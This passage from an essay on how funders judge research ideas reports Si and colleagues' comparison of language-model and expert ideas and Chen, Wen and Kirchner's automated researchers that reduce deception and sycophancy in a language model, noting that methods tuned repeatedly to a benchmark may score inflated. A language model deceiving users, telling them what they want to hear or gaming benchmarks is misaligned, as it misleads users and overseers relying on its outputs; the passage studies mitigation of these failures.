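For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment on research ideas in general. They recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished research afterwards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores.

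| Score | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure once the work was done. Before the work, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00 on average, against 4.83 for the experts'. Afterwards, the model's ideas averaged 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, but this difference was not statistically significant. A funder who had shortlisted the ideas with the highest expected effectiveness would have favoured the model's and gained nothing by it.

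Part of the fall may come from selection. In Si and colleagues' work, the language model wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, a program removed duplicates, and a tournament ranked the rest. The winners may have been overrated, like the top scorer on a leaderboard. If the tournament rewarded the same impressive wording that appealed to the reviewers, their first scores for those ideas would also have been too high. The experts' ideas did not go through a similar selection process.

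The average score of the experts' ideas hardly changed, but this doesn't show that reviewers ranked the individual ideas correctly, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Reviewers of finished research also see results that reviewers of an idea can only guess at. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, whereas a funder also chooses the people who will do the work. The team, AISI's fifth criterion, might predict success better than the idea does, but this experiment couldn't test that.

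### Testing safety methods instead of reading about them

For some safety problems, a funder might not need to judge ideas on paper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI systems try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a language model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The systems proposed training methods and data. Public benchmarks then measured whether the misbehaviour had become rarer and whether the model had kept most of its general ability.

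Here the candidates are methods, and each is scored by trying it out. The best score may be inflated, especially when a system can keep adjusting its method to the benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the strongest methods through tests that the search had not used. The methods still worked on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

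Chen and colleagues also report that the best method against deception from an automated search did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and that giving the systems human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. The comparison with researchers would be fair only if the researchers could also have tested and revised their ideas against the same benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that on problems like these, a shortlist of promising ideas from experts adds little when testing another method takes few resources.

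Trying out methods works only when someone can measure success, and benchmarks can be faulty. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. AISI funded 60 projects, including one by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on the rules and incentives around deployed AI systems. No benchmark can quickly score a theory of that kind, so a funder still has to decide from a written proposal whether it is worth several years of work.
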